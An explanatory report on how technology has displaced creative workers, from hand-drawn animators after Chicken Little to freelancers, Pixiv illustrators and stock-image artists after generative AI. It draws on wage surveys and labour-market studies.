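Half the animation team on *Chicken Little* (2005), Disney's first computer-animated feature without Pixar, came from hand-drawn work. Computer Graphics World's *The Sky's the Limit* (2005) describes an 18-month training program. *Making The Leap*, a conference abstract about the retraining, notes that most of these artists had very little computer experience. One of the filmmakers told Hot Press, in *Foul Play*, that 18 artists who had never used a computer agreed after six months that they would not go back.

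These are success stories told by people promoting the film. Even when half of a new crew comes from hand-drawn animation, those artists can be a small share of the old workforce. If a studio with 500 hand-drawn artists picks 50 for a computer team of 100, half the team comes from hand-drawn work, but 450 artists have not moved. Disney published no figure for how many of its hand-drawn artists moved into computer animation, whether at Disney or elsewhere.

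The closure of Disney's Orlando studio gives some idea of what happened to the others. In Animation World Network's *Moving Forward in the Wake of Disney Orlando Closure*, former staff describe colleagues leaving for California, Canada and India, some without their families. Several founded small studios, one of which closed within five months. Disney kept people on salary for three months and offered some supervisors and technical staff one-year jobs in Los Angeles, often without paying their moving expenses. Many who stayed in Florida took jobs outside animation, and clean-up artists had the fewest options.

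### Acting and timing carried over

Artists who moved successfully to computer animation could reuse much of what they knew about performance, because a digital character still needs a sense of weight, a clear pose and well-timed movement. On *Chicken Little*, former hand-drawn animators sketched a scene on a tablet until the director approved the acting, then posed the digital model to match. Disney also built them a digital version of the charts they had used to time their drawings.

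Frank Gladstone, who ran artistic development at DreamWorks, told Animation World Network that background painters adapted well to lighting digital scenes because they already knew how to paint light. Some clean-up artists understood movement but drew too carefully to succeed as animators on paper. The computer removed that obstacle, and they became animators.

Animators' skill at precise drawing lost most of its value in production. A digital model looks the same in every frame, so the studio no longer needs people to redraw the character consistently or trace a perfect line. Software can also calculate the stages between two poses, which in-betweeners used to draw. On *Chicken Little*, animators left less of this to the software, setting a pose on almost every frame to get the snappy movement of older cartoons, but the in-betweener's separate job still disappeared.

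Effects artists had a harder time. Gladstone said that drawing flames or rain had been spontaneous, while digital effects involved a lot of programming. One Disney artist got around this by sculpting splashes frame by frame, as if drawing them, and worked faster than colleagues who were adjusting a simulation. DreamWorks gave a hand-drawn animator with no computer experience more than ten weeks of classes, and it often took a year or more of work before the tools felt natural.

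### What happened to animators' pay

The union surveyed its members' wages in most years from 1996. The Animation Guild's *A Decade of Animator Wages* (2009) lists these medians for a 40-hour week:

| Year | Mostly hand-drawn animators | Computer animators |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $2,057 | $1,850 |
| 1999 | $2,050 | $1,800 |
| 2001 | $2,200 | $1,882 |
| 2003 | $1,963 | $2,000 |
| 2005 | $1,785 | $2,011 |
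| 2006 | $1,425 | $1,809 |
| 2007 | $1,530 | $1,672 |
| 2008 | $2,080 | $1,745 |

Between 2001 and 2006, median pay fell 35% for animators who drew by hand and 4% for computer animators. The bidding war ended for both groups, so the gap of 31 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the loss of hand-drawn work reduced pay. The estimate excludes animators who found no work.

Pay for animators who drew by hand jumped 36% in 2008, which the union attributed to new hiring. Disney was returning to hand drawing for *The Princess and the Frog* (2009). But only 18% to 23% of members answered the surveys, and few animators still drew by hand, so part of the jump may just reflect who replied.

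Learning the new technology did not guarantee a raise. Computer animators' median pay fell 7% from 2001 to 2008 while consumer prices rose about 22%, so their pay bought roughly a quarter less. Hulett attributed the overall pattern to supply and demand, saying that long contracts from the boom had expired and many more people were looking for work.

### Why total employment grew

With better tools, studios could have made the same number of films with far fewer people. A former hand-drawn animator on *Chicken Little* completed more than 16 feet of film a week, about 11 seconds, compared with 3 or 4 feet on an earlier computer-animated film. Around 2004, Gladstone thought 50 or 60 people could make an animated feature, while *Snow White* had needed more than 750 artists.

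The big studios instead made more films and filled them with detail. The title character of *Chicken Little* had more than 76,000 separate feathers. Studios needed people to build the characters, give them movable skeletons, light the scenes and keep the feathers from passing through other objects. Few of these jobs had existed in hand-drawn production. By November 2009 the union had 587 technical directors, who handle this kind of work, and 484 animators and assistant animators.

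The Animation Guild's *Employment ups and downs* (2007) reports that new hiring at DreamWorks, Sony and other studios soon offset Disney's layoffs of feature staff in early 2007. In television, more shows meant more jobs for American writers, designers and storyboard artists, even though studios in Asia and Canada did most of the animating. The number of people working at union studios rose from 2,617 in May 2010 (The Animation Guild, *Who's Working in What Classifications*, 2010) to 3,418 in December 2015 (Hulett, *Current Guild Stats*, 2015).

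The new jobs often went to new people. In the same 2010 post, the union reported that veterans with 20 years in hand-drawn animation were finding it harder to get work, although 87% of its members had jobs. Its membership in 2009 was about the same as in the mid-1990s, so those two totals alone don't show that computer-generated features had replaced hand-drawn ones. Union totals also depend on which studios have union contracts. Sony's production studio, for example, had none.

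Federal data cover the whole country but are no better at showing what happened to particular crafts. Trade Colleges' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* reproduces two official figures for the combined occupation, 57,100 jobs in 2024 and 21,280 employees. Self-employment probably accounts for most of the difference. The pay-data site Wagedex puts employees' median pay at $75,270 in May 2019, before generative AI. A union computer animator earning the 2008 median would have made about $91,000 for a full year's work, so the union's surveys describe the better-paid part of the profession and offer little evidence about what happened to freelancers and people at small studios.

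## How much did workers in shrinking occupations lose?

Hollywood's animation union had about as many members in 2009 as in the mid-1990s, yet veterans of hand-drawn films were struggling to find work. Headcounts don't show this kind of loss because they measure how many jobs are filled, regardless of who fills them. They can also exaggerate losses, because a trade that shrinks from 1,000 workers to 500 has the same headcount whether the other 500 retired, found better jobs or spent years unemployed.

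Researchers can distinguish these outcomes using records that follow the same people for decades. The records include a typist's pay after she leaves typing, so researchers can compare it with the pay of similar people whose occupations did not shrink. The best evidence of this kind covers shrinking occupations in general, not just the creative trades.

### Following Swedish workers for 28 years

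*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses government records that cover everyone in Sweden. Its main sample is 877,324 people aged 25 to 36 who had jobs in 1985. Most people of that age had settled on an occupation, and none would turn 65 before the records ended in 2013.

Edin and colleagues counted an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. They used American figures because Sweden's later job categories merge many small occupations into larger ones, which hides some of the steepest declines. By this definition, 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined, and 8% worked in occupations whose decline was linked to technology. The study does not list all of these occupations. Its examples include typists, telephone operators, welders,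 butchers and film projectionists, but not typesetters or photo-processing workers.

From the start, people in declining occupations were more often men, had less schooling and were much more likely to work in manufacturing than other workers. The basic comparison therefore adjusts for gender, age, education, county and 1985 pay. Military test scores suggest that this worked fairly well. Men in declining occupations had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on cognitive tests, but the gap nearly disappeared after the adjustment.

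A stricter comparison also adjusts for how pay in each occupation usually rises with age, how fast the occupation had been growing, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1986 prediction for it. It then compares people within the same broad type of occupation and the same industry.

| Difference for workers who started in declining occupations | Basic comparison | Stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
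| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | −5.0% | −1.8% |
| Total earnings, lowest-paid third of each occupation | −11% | −8% |
| Years in employment (average 23.4) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Chance of having the same occupation in 2013 (average 29%) | −11 points | −4.5 points |
| Employment in the occupation by 2013, relative to others | −33% | −20% |

The average loss was 2% to 5% of earnings over 28 years, or between one and two years of a worker's starting pay. The smaller estimate comes from the stricter comparison, between workers in similar occupations, but it isn't necessarily better. Similar occupations tend to shrink together, so the occupations being compared differed less in how much they shrank, as the last row of the table shows.

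Edin and colleagues regard their estimates as upper limits, because technology probably raised the pay of the workers used for comparison. But people who left declining occupations may have competed for jobs in similar occupations and held down pay there, which would make the estimates too low. When the researchers excluded job categories that mixed declining and stable occupations, the estimated loss rose slightly, to between 3% and 6%.

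Workers often changed occupation whether or not theirs was shrinking. By 2013, about 70% of the whole sample had left their 1985 occupation or were no longer working. Those who stayed in declining occupations did not earn significantly less than those who left, perhaps because those departures reduced competition for the remaining jobs.

Losses built up gradually and were largest in the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s. Recessions also affected when photofinishing lost jobs.

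### Why the lowest paid lost most

A small average loss can include large individual losses. If ten workers out of 100 lose half their earnings and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 5%. In Sweden, workers whose 1985 earnings were in the bottom third of their occupation lost 8% to 11% of their later earnings and more than a year of employment. For the best-paid third, the estimates range from a small loss to a small gain.

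A simple economic model predicts the opposite. Edin and colleagues illustrate the prediction with typists and cashiers. Suppose anyone can change jobs freely and demand for typists falls. The best typists are unlikely to be equally outstanding cashiers, so they have the most to lose. The worst typists earned little and can earn nearly as much at a cash register.

The prediction changes if switching occupations takes time, but less time for people who are good at the new job. Many of the best typists would also make good cashiers, so employers would hire them quickly. The worst typists would mostly be poor cashiers too. Because they would face a long search for a badly paid job, many of them would stay in typing and accept lower pay.

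Layoffs make this worse, because a typist who loses her job has to search for a new one even if she wants to keep typing. In this version of the model, the lowest-paid workers leave the occupation mainly when they are forced out, while the best paid leave by choice. The Swedish data fit this fairly well. Workers at the bottom and top of an occupation's pay range were more likely to leave than those in the middle, although the estimate for the top is imprecise.

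The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Edin and colleagues added switching costs and layoffs to explain results that the simpler model could not. The records also don't include hours worked. Some people in the lowest-paid third may have been part-timers in less secure jobs, which could explain part of their larger losses.

The lowest-paid third spent about 63 more days unemployed and 10 more days in state retraining than comparable workers. Together, these account for only 22% of their lost employment. The rest may have been private training, job searches without benefits, or time outside the labor force.

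People aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost a similar amount on average, 1.5% to 6%. Slightly earlier retirement accounted for about half of their lost employment. Older hand compositors probably fared worse when the Linotype arrived.

Earnings also leave out effects on health. In *Mortality, Morbidity and Occupational Decline*, Hernnäs found that Swedish workers in declining occupations spent more days in the hospital and used more prescription drugs to treat mental health problems and alcohol and drug abuse. They also had a higher risk of death, and the increase was largest for the lowest paid in each occupation.

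### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

The automation of American telephone exchanges lets researchers separate people who lost a job from people who never got the chance to take it. Operators, most of them young women, connected calls by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T introduced mechanical switching one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched earlier, later or not at all, and links individual women's census records across decades.

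The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the main results. More than 300 of the roughly 3,000 cities in the study switched during the period. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Operating made up only about 2% of this age group's jobs, but turnover was so high that the switch may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of young women in the years when operating was most common.

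Women who were already operators when their city switched were less likely to be working ten years later than operators in cities that had not switched, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

The young women who came after the switchboard operators were as likely to find work as before. Some became typists or secretaries, which paid about as much as operating a switchboard, and others took worse-paid jobs such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found that some of the job growth was in new kinds of work. There is no sign in the limited wage records from the period that women's pay settled at a much lower level.

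Would-be operators therefore lost much less when AT&T automated than the women already at the switchboards did. A 17-year-old could train as a typist instead, while an experienced operator had to start again in a job where her experience was worth little. The younger women had that option because other employers wanted more typists and secretaries. If the same technology had also replaced typists, they would have had fewer alternatives.

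### When the old job requires new skills

Workers can be displaced from an occupation even if it isn't shrinking. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) studies Americans who had lost their jobs, using online job advertisements to measure how much the skills required in each occupation had changed. It estimates that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

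Technological change accounts for 45 percent of the average earnings loss after a layoff, whatever caused the layoff. If displaced workers earn $10,000 a year less on average, technology accounts for $4,500 of it. New openings in their old occupation require skills they don't have, so they move to lower-paying occupations where their existing skills are still useful. Braxton and Taska found that the result comes mainly from workers leaving the occupations most exposed to technological change.

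Film strippers who lost their jobs in the 1990s had a similar problem, because they had to compete with applicants who already knew the new software.

In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that even technology that helps workers can reduce some people's earnings. They compared patent text with descriptions of job tasks to separate technologies that save labor from those that make workers more useful, then examined US earnings records. Labor-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job losses for all kinds of workers. Technology that makes workers more useful predicted higher employment and total pay in an occupation, but also lower earnings for workers already in it, mainly the older or highly paid.

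That second pattern resembles animation, where total employment grew while experienced hand-drawn artists lost work. It differs from the Swedish result, in which the lowest paid lost most, probably because the two studies measure different risks. The weakest workers have the most trouble finding another job when an occupation shrinks, but people who were highly paid for the old methods have more to lose when it grows and its methods change.

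### Would faster decline cost workers more?

Edin and colleagues think Swedish workers' losses were modest partly because their occupations shrank gradually. Employers could reduce staff through retirements, young people could choose other occupations, and workers could look for a new job before losing the old one.

How fast an occupation shrinks affects whether its workers can stay until they retire. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers with evenly spread ages and 40-year careers. Over ten years, 250 of them retire. If the occupation then needs fewer than 750 workers, some must leave before retirement even if employers hire nobody.

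| Rate of decline | Half-life | Jobs left after ten years | Minimum number who leave before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest that counts as decline in the Swedish study | 77 years | 914 | 0 |
| US prepress technicians, 2000–2025 | 9.5 years | 482 | 268 |
| US photofinishing firms, 2000–2006 | 4.3 years | 199 | 551 |

Many of those early leavers would go voluntarily. In the full Swedish sample, workers left their occupations fast enough that an occupation would halve in about 16 years if nobody replaced them. Prepress and photofinishing shrank faster than that, so the Swedish averages probably understate what workers in those two fields lost.

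The size of prepress technicians' losses is hard to estimate. Edin and colleagues' estimates imply that each 1% fall in an occupation's employment is associated with roughly 0.1% lower career earnings for its workers. Extending that relationship to prepress technicians would give a loss of 13% to 22%, but this extrapolates far beyond the declines in the data. Edin and colleagues report that counting only steeper declines usually gives larger losses, though not on every measure. In the basic comparison, Swedish workers whose occupations shrank by more than half, by the American measure, lost 2.4 years of starting pay, versus 2.1 years for all declining occupations. As a share of average total earnings, however, they lost 3.6%, versus 5%. The comparison group for the steepest declines included some occupations that shrank by 25% to 50%, which would make the losses look smaller.

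Barth, Hoen and colleagues studied somewhat faster declines in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway*. They followed 1.1 million employees aged 22 to 45 from 2007 to 2024 and applied the same 25% threshold over 17 years instead of 32. Workers who started in declining occupations worked as many years as comparable workers but earned about 1 million kroner less in total. That is about 56,000 kroner a year, or 15% of average 2007 pay in the slowest-growing quarter of occupations.

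The loss is smaller as a share of later pay, because pay rises with age, but it is probably larger than in Sweden. By a second measure, the loss is 1.2 years of each worker's 2007 pay, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss. One of the declining groups, "graphic artists, photographers, and related trades workers", shrank by 53%, but the loss estimates are for all declining occupations combined.

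Evidence from mass layoffs suggests that workers lose more when their jobs disappear suddenly than when their occupation shrinks gradually, especially in the United States. Studies that Edin and colleagues cite found that Swedish workers earned 4% to 6% less per year in the five to ten years after a mass layoff, and that American workers lost 7% to 14%. These figures aren't directly comparable with losses over a whole career. The telephone operators' experience also suggests that sudden job loss is worse. AT&T took decades to automate the whole network, but each city's operators lost their work almost at once.

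Sweden's institutions may also have limited the damage. Its unions generally accepted new technology and expected the government to help displaced workers find jobs, and some evidence suggests that state retraining raised earnings. The job guarantees of 1974 gave New York's newspaper printers stronger protection, but few other workers in the creative trades had anything similar. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in a smaller, noisier American sample, so Swedish policy is probably not the only reason losses in Sweden were modest.

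Edin and colleagues warn that rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations faster and worsen job prospects generally. They also note that past declines largely spared the most skilled occupations. People who have spent years learning a specialized skill may lose more when demand for it falls. Hand-drawn animators' pay fell after 2001, which is consistent with this.

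## How fast did generative AI change online markets for creative work?

Researchers needed 28 years of Swedish records to see how a shrinking occupation affects its workers. Online marketplaces record jobs, bids and sales as they happen, so researchers could look for effects of generative AI within months. Clients on freelance sites posted fewer writing and image jobs within about eight months of ChatGPT's release, and illustrators on a Japanese art site posted less within half a year of a new image generator's release. It is harder to tell how much money creative workers lost and how many left.

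### Why freelance sites react first

AI's effects can show up sooner in freelance work than on a company's payroll, because a client on a site such as Upwork can simply not post the next job, while a company has to dismiss an illustrator or wait for her to leave. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, who carried out one of the first studies of Upwork, give this reason for choosing the site in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. They add that early AI could take over only some of an employee's tasks, while a freelance job is often a single task with a clear result, such as a logo, which leaves the client no reason to hire anyone if software can do it.

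The same features make freelance sites a poor guide to employment in general. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that these sites cover a small part of the labor market and mostly leave out teams and firms. Effects that take months on a freelance site could take years among employees.

### Release dates as experiments

The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney reached the public around the middle of 2022, and ChatGPT followed on November 30. Few freelancers or clients had planned for these releases, so researchers could treat each one as a natural experiment and use difference-in-differences, with work that the new tool couldn't do as the comparison group.

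Hui and colleagues compared freelancers in work exposed to ChatGPT, such as copyediting and proofreading, with freelancers in areas such as data entry and video editing. After ChatGPT came out, the exposed freelancers won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less, which implies about 3% less per contract. Image generators had effects of the same size on designers and others who sold images. The data cover only the first six to eight months after each release, and both declines were still growing at the end.

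Özge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job posts instead, using 1.4 million of them from July 2021 to July 2023. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* gives their results. Each figure is a change relative to "manual-intensive" work, such as audio and video editing:

| Type of work | Tool | Relative change in posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | ChatGPT | −30% |
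| Software and web development | ChatGPT | −21% |
| Engineering | ChatGPT | −10% |
| All automation-prone work | ChatGPT | −21% |
| Graphic design and 3D modeling | Image generators | −17% |

These estimates may include a slowdown that began earlier. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) notes that growth in automation-prone posts peaked in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and turned negative several months before its release. Growth in image posts also peaked before the image generators arrived. Difference-in-differences removes a slowdown only if it affected automation-prone and other work equally. But Demirci and colleagues found that posts fell most in the kinds of work where people were searching Google for ChatGPT, a pattern that a general slowdown would not produce.

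Early studies disagreed about image work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) mentions a 2023 study that estimated less disruption there, while Hui and Demirci both found clear losses. Much of the disagreement is probably due to which AI release each study used as its starting point, since ChatGPT could not generate images at first. Suppose clients posted 1,000 illustration jobs a month until mid-2022, cut back to 830 by November because of Midjourney, and then stayed at that level. A study that measures change from mid-2022 would find a 17% drop, but one that measures it from ChatGPT's release in November would find almost none. Measures of exposure to language models can also miss losses in image work, because they were not designed to capture what image generators can do.

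### Fewer posts, lower pay or fewer people?

Hui and colleagues counted contracts per freelancer, so their 2% fall could easily come from the same market as a 21% fall in job posts. Suppose 100 freelancers share 500 contracts a month. If clients cut back to 400 contracts and 15 freelancers give up, the other 85 average 4.7 contracts instead of 5. Total work has fallen by 20%, but work per remaining freelancer has fallen by only 6%. Freelancers can also replace lost writing jobs with other work, and some posts never lead to a contract.

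In the data that Demirci and colleagues used, posts for automation-prone jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT, while clients' budget per post rose by 5.7%. The rise may only mean that clients stopped posting the lowest-paying jobs, much as median pay in photo processing rose when the lowest-paying stores dropped out. Taken together, the two changes mean that clients were offering about 16% less in total.

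Applications per post rose 8.6% even though total applications fell by about 14%, because clients cut back on posts faster than freelancers cut back on applications. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in data on all the jobs and bids on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. Some freelancers depend on these sites for a full-time income and can't easily leave. AI also saves them time on each job, which makes bidding worthwhile even when they win less often.

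The choice of measure also affects how AI compares with older technologies. Demirci and colleagues, who measured job posts on one website, considered AI's effects much stronger than those of earlier automation. According to The Decoder, they cited French industries where employment fell by only 3.2% when robot use rose by 20%. Hui and colleagues, who measured contracts and earnings, thought the effects they found were about as large as those of industrial robots. The French figure measures employment rather than job posts, so the comparison can't show that AI displaces people faster.

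### Freelancers who gained work

Demand fell for some freelance skills and rose for others. Ole Teutloff and colleagues sorted about 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 by skill. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report, demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the level expected from earlier trends. Demand for machine learning skills rose 24%, demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, and freelance demand as a whole kept growing.

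Writers could not easily move into the growing fields, because clients there wanted experience. Demand for novices fell even in work that AI made more valuable. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) found that the largest declines in work that AI could replace were in short-term jobs. Beginners often use short jobs to build a reputation.

Liu and colleagues found that some freelancers shifted toward programming, which ChatGPT made easier to learn and which paid an average of $345 a job, compared with $239 for other work. Those who moved earned more, but they were mainly people who already had high ratings and earned more per bid. Many also entered a field where demand was falling, which increased competition for the programmers already there.

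Narrower AI tools had similar effects before ChatGPT, but generative AI affected many kinds of work at once. When Google improved its translation software for one language pair after another, the number of ordinary translation jobs on a freelance site fell by 13% to 20%, while translation that required creative rewriting was unaffected. When a design-contest site got an automatic logo maker, many lower-tier designers left and better designers concentrated on complex contests.

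### Illustrators on Pixiv

Unlike freelance sites, which record what clients want to buy, Pixiv records what artists make. It is the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Kim, Jin and Lee (*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, 2026) collected every post from around the launch of NovelAI's image generator on October 3, 2022. NovelAI was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI had produced about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

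Comic artists have to draw the same character in panel after panel, and NovelAI could not keep details such as hair and clothes consistent. Illustrators usually need only one good picture. Kim and colleagues therefore used 59,887 comic artists as a comparison group for 674,668 illustrators. All of them had posted before the launch, and the two groups' uploads had moved together until then.

In the six months from October 2022, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend. Estimates for single months ranged from 5% to 18%. The average combines very different responses:

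| Group of illustrators | Change in uploads relative to similar comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10% |
| Most posts linked to sites that sell their work | −14% |
| Other illustrators | −9% |
| Top 1% by number of uploads | About −15% |
| Between the top 1% and the median | −7% to −10% |
| Bottom half by number of uploads | +7% |

Part of the 14% gap for commercial illustrators comes from their comparison group, commercial comic artists, posting more, rather than from illustrators posting less. After the launch, commercial comic artists posted about 12% more relative to other comic artists.

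The increase in the bottom half may come from beginners who used AI for sketches or small corrections without labeling the result as AI art, though Kim and colleagues call this speculative. The increase also helps explain why studies of prominent artists and photographers had found larger declines, of 21% to 38%, since those studies left out the many occasional artists who cut back little or not at all.

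After the launch, under 0.5% of established artists posted mostly AI images, and newcomers uploaded about 90% of the AI illustrations. A typical newcomer who used AI posted 15 illustrations a month, while an established illustrator posted between one and two. The competition came mostly from newcomers using a new tool, as it did in animation, where studios often hired newcomers for computer-generated films.

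#### How the study measured competition

Most Pixiv artists draw characters from existing franchises, such as Pokémon. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues calculated an "AI invasion index" by dividing the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted per month after the launch by the number of all illustrations posted per month before it. If artists had posted 1,000 pictures of a game's characters a month before the launch, and newcomers posted 300 AI pictures of them a month afterward, the index would be 0.3. The index ranged from almost zero for some franchises to around 0.6 for the video game *Genshin Impact*.

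Viewers paid less attention to human illustrators in franchises with more AI pictures. Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like, fell by 28% to 32% per illustration overall, relative to comics. Each 0.1 increase in a franchise's index went with a further drop of roughly 11%. Uploads also fell more in franchises with a higher index, but only by about 1.5% for each 0.1, and that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from human artists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this made the artists post less. Some artists may have stopped posting for other reasons, such as fear that AI companies would train on their pictures.

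Bookmarks matter financially because artists on Pixiv use attention to sell subscriptions, commissions and books. But the study has no data on income, and an artist with loyal subscribers could lose a third of her bookmarks and still keep most of her earnings.

#### How artists changed their subjects

The most exposed illustrators moved away from subjects popular with AI users. Artists label their pictures with tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform", and the most exposed illustrators were the 15% whose usual tags attracted the most AI pictures. Before the launch, about 20% of the tags they used were among the tenth of all tags that attracted the most AI pictures. Afterward that share fell by about two percentage points, while other illustrators used these tags slightly more.

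Illustrators in the franchises that AI had entered most heavily also spread their work over more subjects. Someone who had drawn only Pokémon might add characters from the comic *Naruto* to reduce the risk that AI would take over everything she drew. The change was small, an average of 0.06 more franchises a month than among other illustrators, or the equivalent of one artist in 17 adding a single franchise.

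These adjustments may have continued after March 2023, when the study's data end. In May, Pixiv restricted mass uploads and how AI pictures appeared to viewers, so later data would have mixed the effects of AI with those of the new rules.

### A stock-image site lets AI pictures in

The evidence from Pixiv shows how artists responded to AI pictures, but not whether anyone bought them. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, measured sales on a large site that licenses stock images. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site still banned AI images of real brands for copyright reasons, so Goldberg and Lam could compare search terms where AI images could compete, such as "tennis ball", with brand names such as "Starbucks".

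Their 2025 version separates the first six months after the announcement from the later period. A 2026 version, summarized in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), gives updated overall estimates. All the figures below are for pictures made without AI, relative to brand searches, and the 2025 figures are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates:

| Pictures made without AI | First six months (2025 version) | Seventh month onward (2025 version) | Overall (2026 version) |
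|---|---|---|---|
| New images | −14% | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | −16% | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | −13% | −32% | −28% |

Artists began to leave before the new policy took effect. Sales and new images fell by about the same percentage in those first six months, so sales may have dropped mainly because artists were offering less. Later, sales fell considerably more than new images, which suggests buyers were choosing AI pictures instead.

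The 2026 version estimates that total sales rose 82%. For every 100 pictures buyers had licensed before, they now licensed 182, of which 72 came from artists working without AI and about 110 were AI pictures. Cheap typesetting had also increased demand, but publishers needed compositors to set the extra pages. In this market, AI pictures accounted for all of the growth and replaced some of the existing sales.

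Prices could not fall, because the site charges the same for every image. Artists receive a third of what the buyer pays, so an artist earns $1 for each picture when a buyer pays $30 a month for ten. An artist's income therefore depends on how many pictures she sells. Since sales of images made without AI fell 28% and the number of artists fell 29%, average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. A survey of the artists who were still selling might show no loss of income, like the wage surveys that missed newspaper photographers who had lost their jobs.

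The 29% includes artists who switched to AI, and some of the others may have sold only a few pictures a year, so it does not measure how many people lost their livelihoods. If some artists left the site altogether, the supply of brand pictures would have fallen too, and the comparison would understate the effect.

Generative AI may have hurt weaker and stronger sellers in different ways, which would explain why the studies seem to disagree about who lost most. On the stock-image site, the average quality of pictures made without AI rose slightly, probably because weaker artists left. On Upwork, freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same occupation, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that this result is not always statistically significant. Weaker sellers may leave when competition increases because they have little income to lose. Stronger ones may stay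 but be unable to charge as much extra for quality, because clients can get acceptable work from cheaper freelancers who use AI.

### What freelancers in Bangladesh and Kenya report

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Of these, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of the 16 thought it was replacing other people, such as beginners or those in other fields.

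One former graphic designer said his circle had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5. By 2025, people were charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another freelancer said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can use that argument to get a lower price even if they never use AI.

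Hasan calls this an "adoption bind". Each freelancer has a reason to use AI because it saves time and competitors use it. But once everyone works faster, clients expect to pay less. If a designer who used to make one $5 logo an hour can make three with AI, she earns $15 an hour until the price falls. If the price falls to $1.50 a logo, she earns $4.50 an hour, less than she did before using AI.

The interviews can't show how common this is. Only three people described price pressure directly, 25 of the 30 were students, and none said their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

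Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They reported that AI had changed how they worked and that competition was increasing. Latif also scored the tasks in writing, transcription, virtual assistance and web development. The model predicts large changes in all four but smaller risks to income, partly because AI also saves freelancers time on unpaid work. That saving helps them little if they can't find paid work to fill the time. The scores estimate how AI could affect these jobs, so they are closer to a measure of exposure than a count of losses.

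### Upwork from 2023 to 2026

Most of the platform studies stop in 2023, when the tools were much weaker than they are now. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) has newer figures from Upwork. OpenAI and Upwork employ the researchers, and both companies benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers work well together. The report describes trends and doesn't try to establish their causes.

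Writing kept losing ground. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. Its share of all posts then fell again over the following year:

| Type of work | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
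| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

At the latest rate of decline, content writing's share of posts would halve in less than two years. This figure is not comparable with the half-lives of occupations, because it measures the mix of jobs on one site rather than the number of people in a trade. The share can also fall because other work grows, even if the number of writing posts does not fall.

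The figures support the idea that people stopped hiring writers because they could use ChatGPT themselves. Content writing makes up over 14% of ChatGPT conversations in the sample, but video and animation only about 1%. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 either were relatively common on ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or were less common and gained share. But 14 of the other 20 lost share even though people rarely used ChatGPT for them, so something else must have reduced demand there.

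The early studies used video editing as a comparison group because AI could do little of it. By 2025, clients were asking for AI-generated video together with editing and motion graphics, so freelancers who make videos are now partly selling their ability to use AI. Whether this lasts may depend on how soon clients can get a finished video without hiring a freelancer.

AI-related freelance projects are larger than others but pay only slightly more per hour. Their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same kind of work and month, while hourly rates were about 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers on AI-related projects worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

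### How many months it took

Some effects on these markets became measurable within half a year, and most within about ten months. The table counts from the event that each study used as its starting point:

| Market | Starting point | Months of data afterward | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv illustrations | NovelAI, October 2022 | 6 | Monthly declines of 5% to 18% |
| Stock images | Site's announcement, December 2022 | More than 6 | Sales without AI fell 13%, then 32% |
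| Upwork contracts and earnings | Image generators and ChatGPT, 2022 | 6 to 8 | Losses still growing at the end |
| Freelance writing and coding posts | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8 | Down 21% on average |
| Freelance image posts | Image generators, mid-2022 | About 12 | Down 17%, with no sign of recovery |
| Freelance posts by skill | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 10 | Writing and translation down 20% to 50% |

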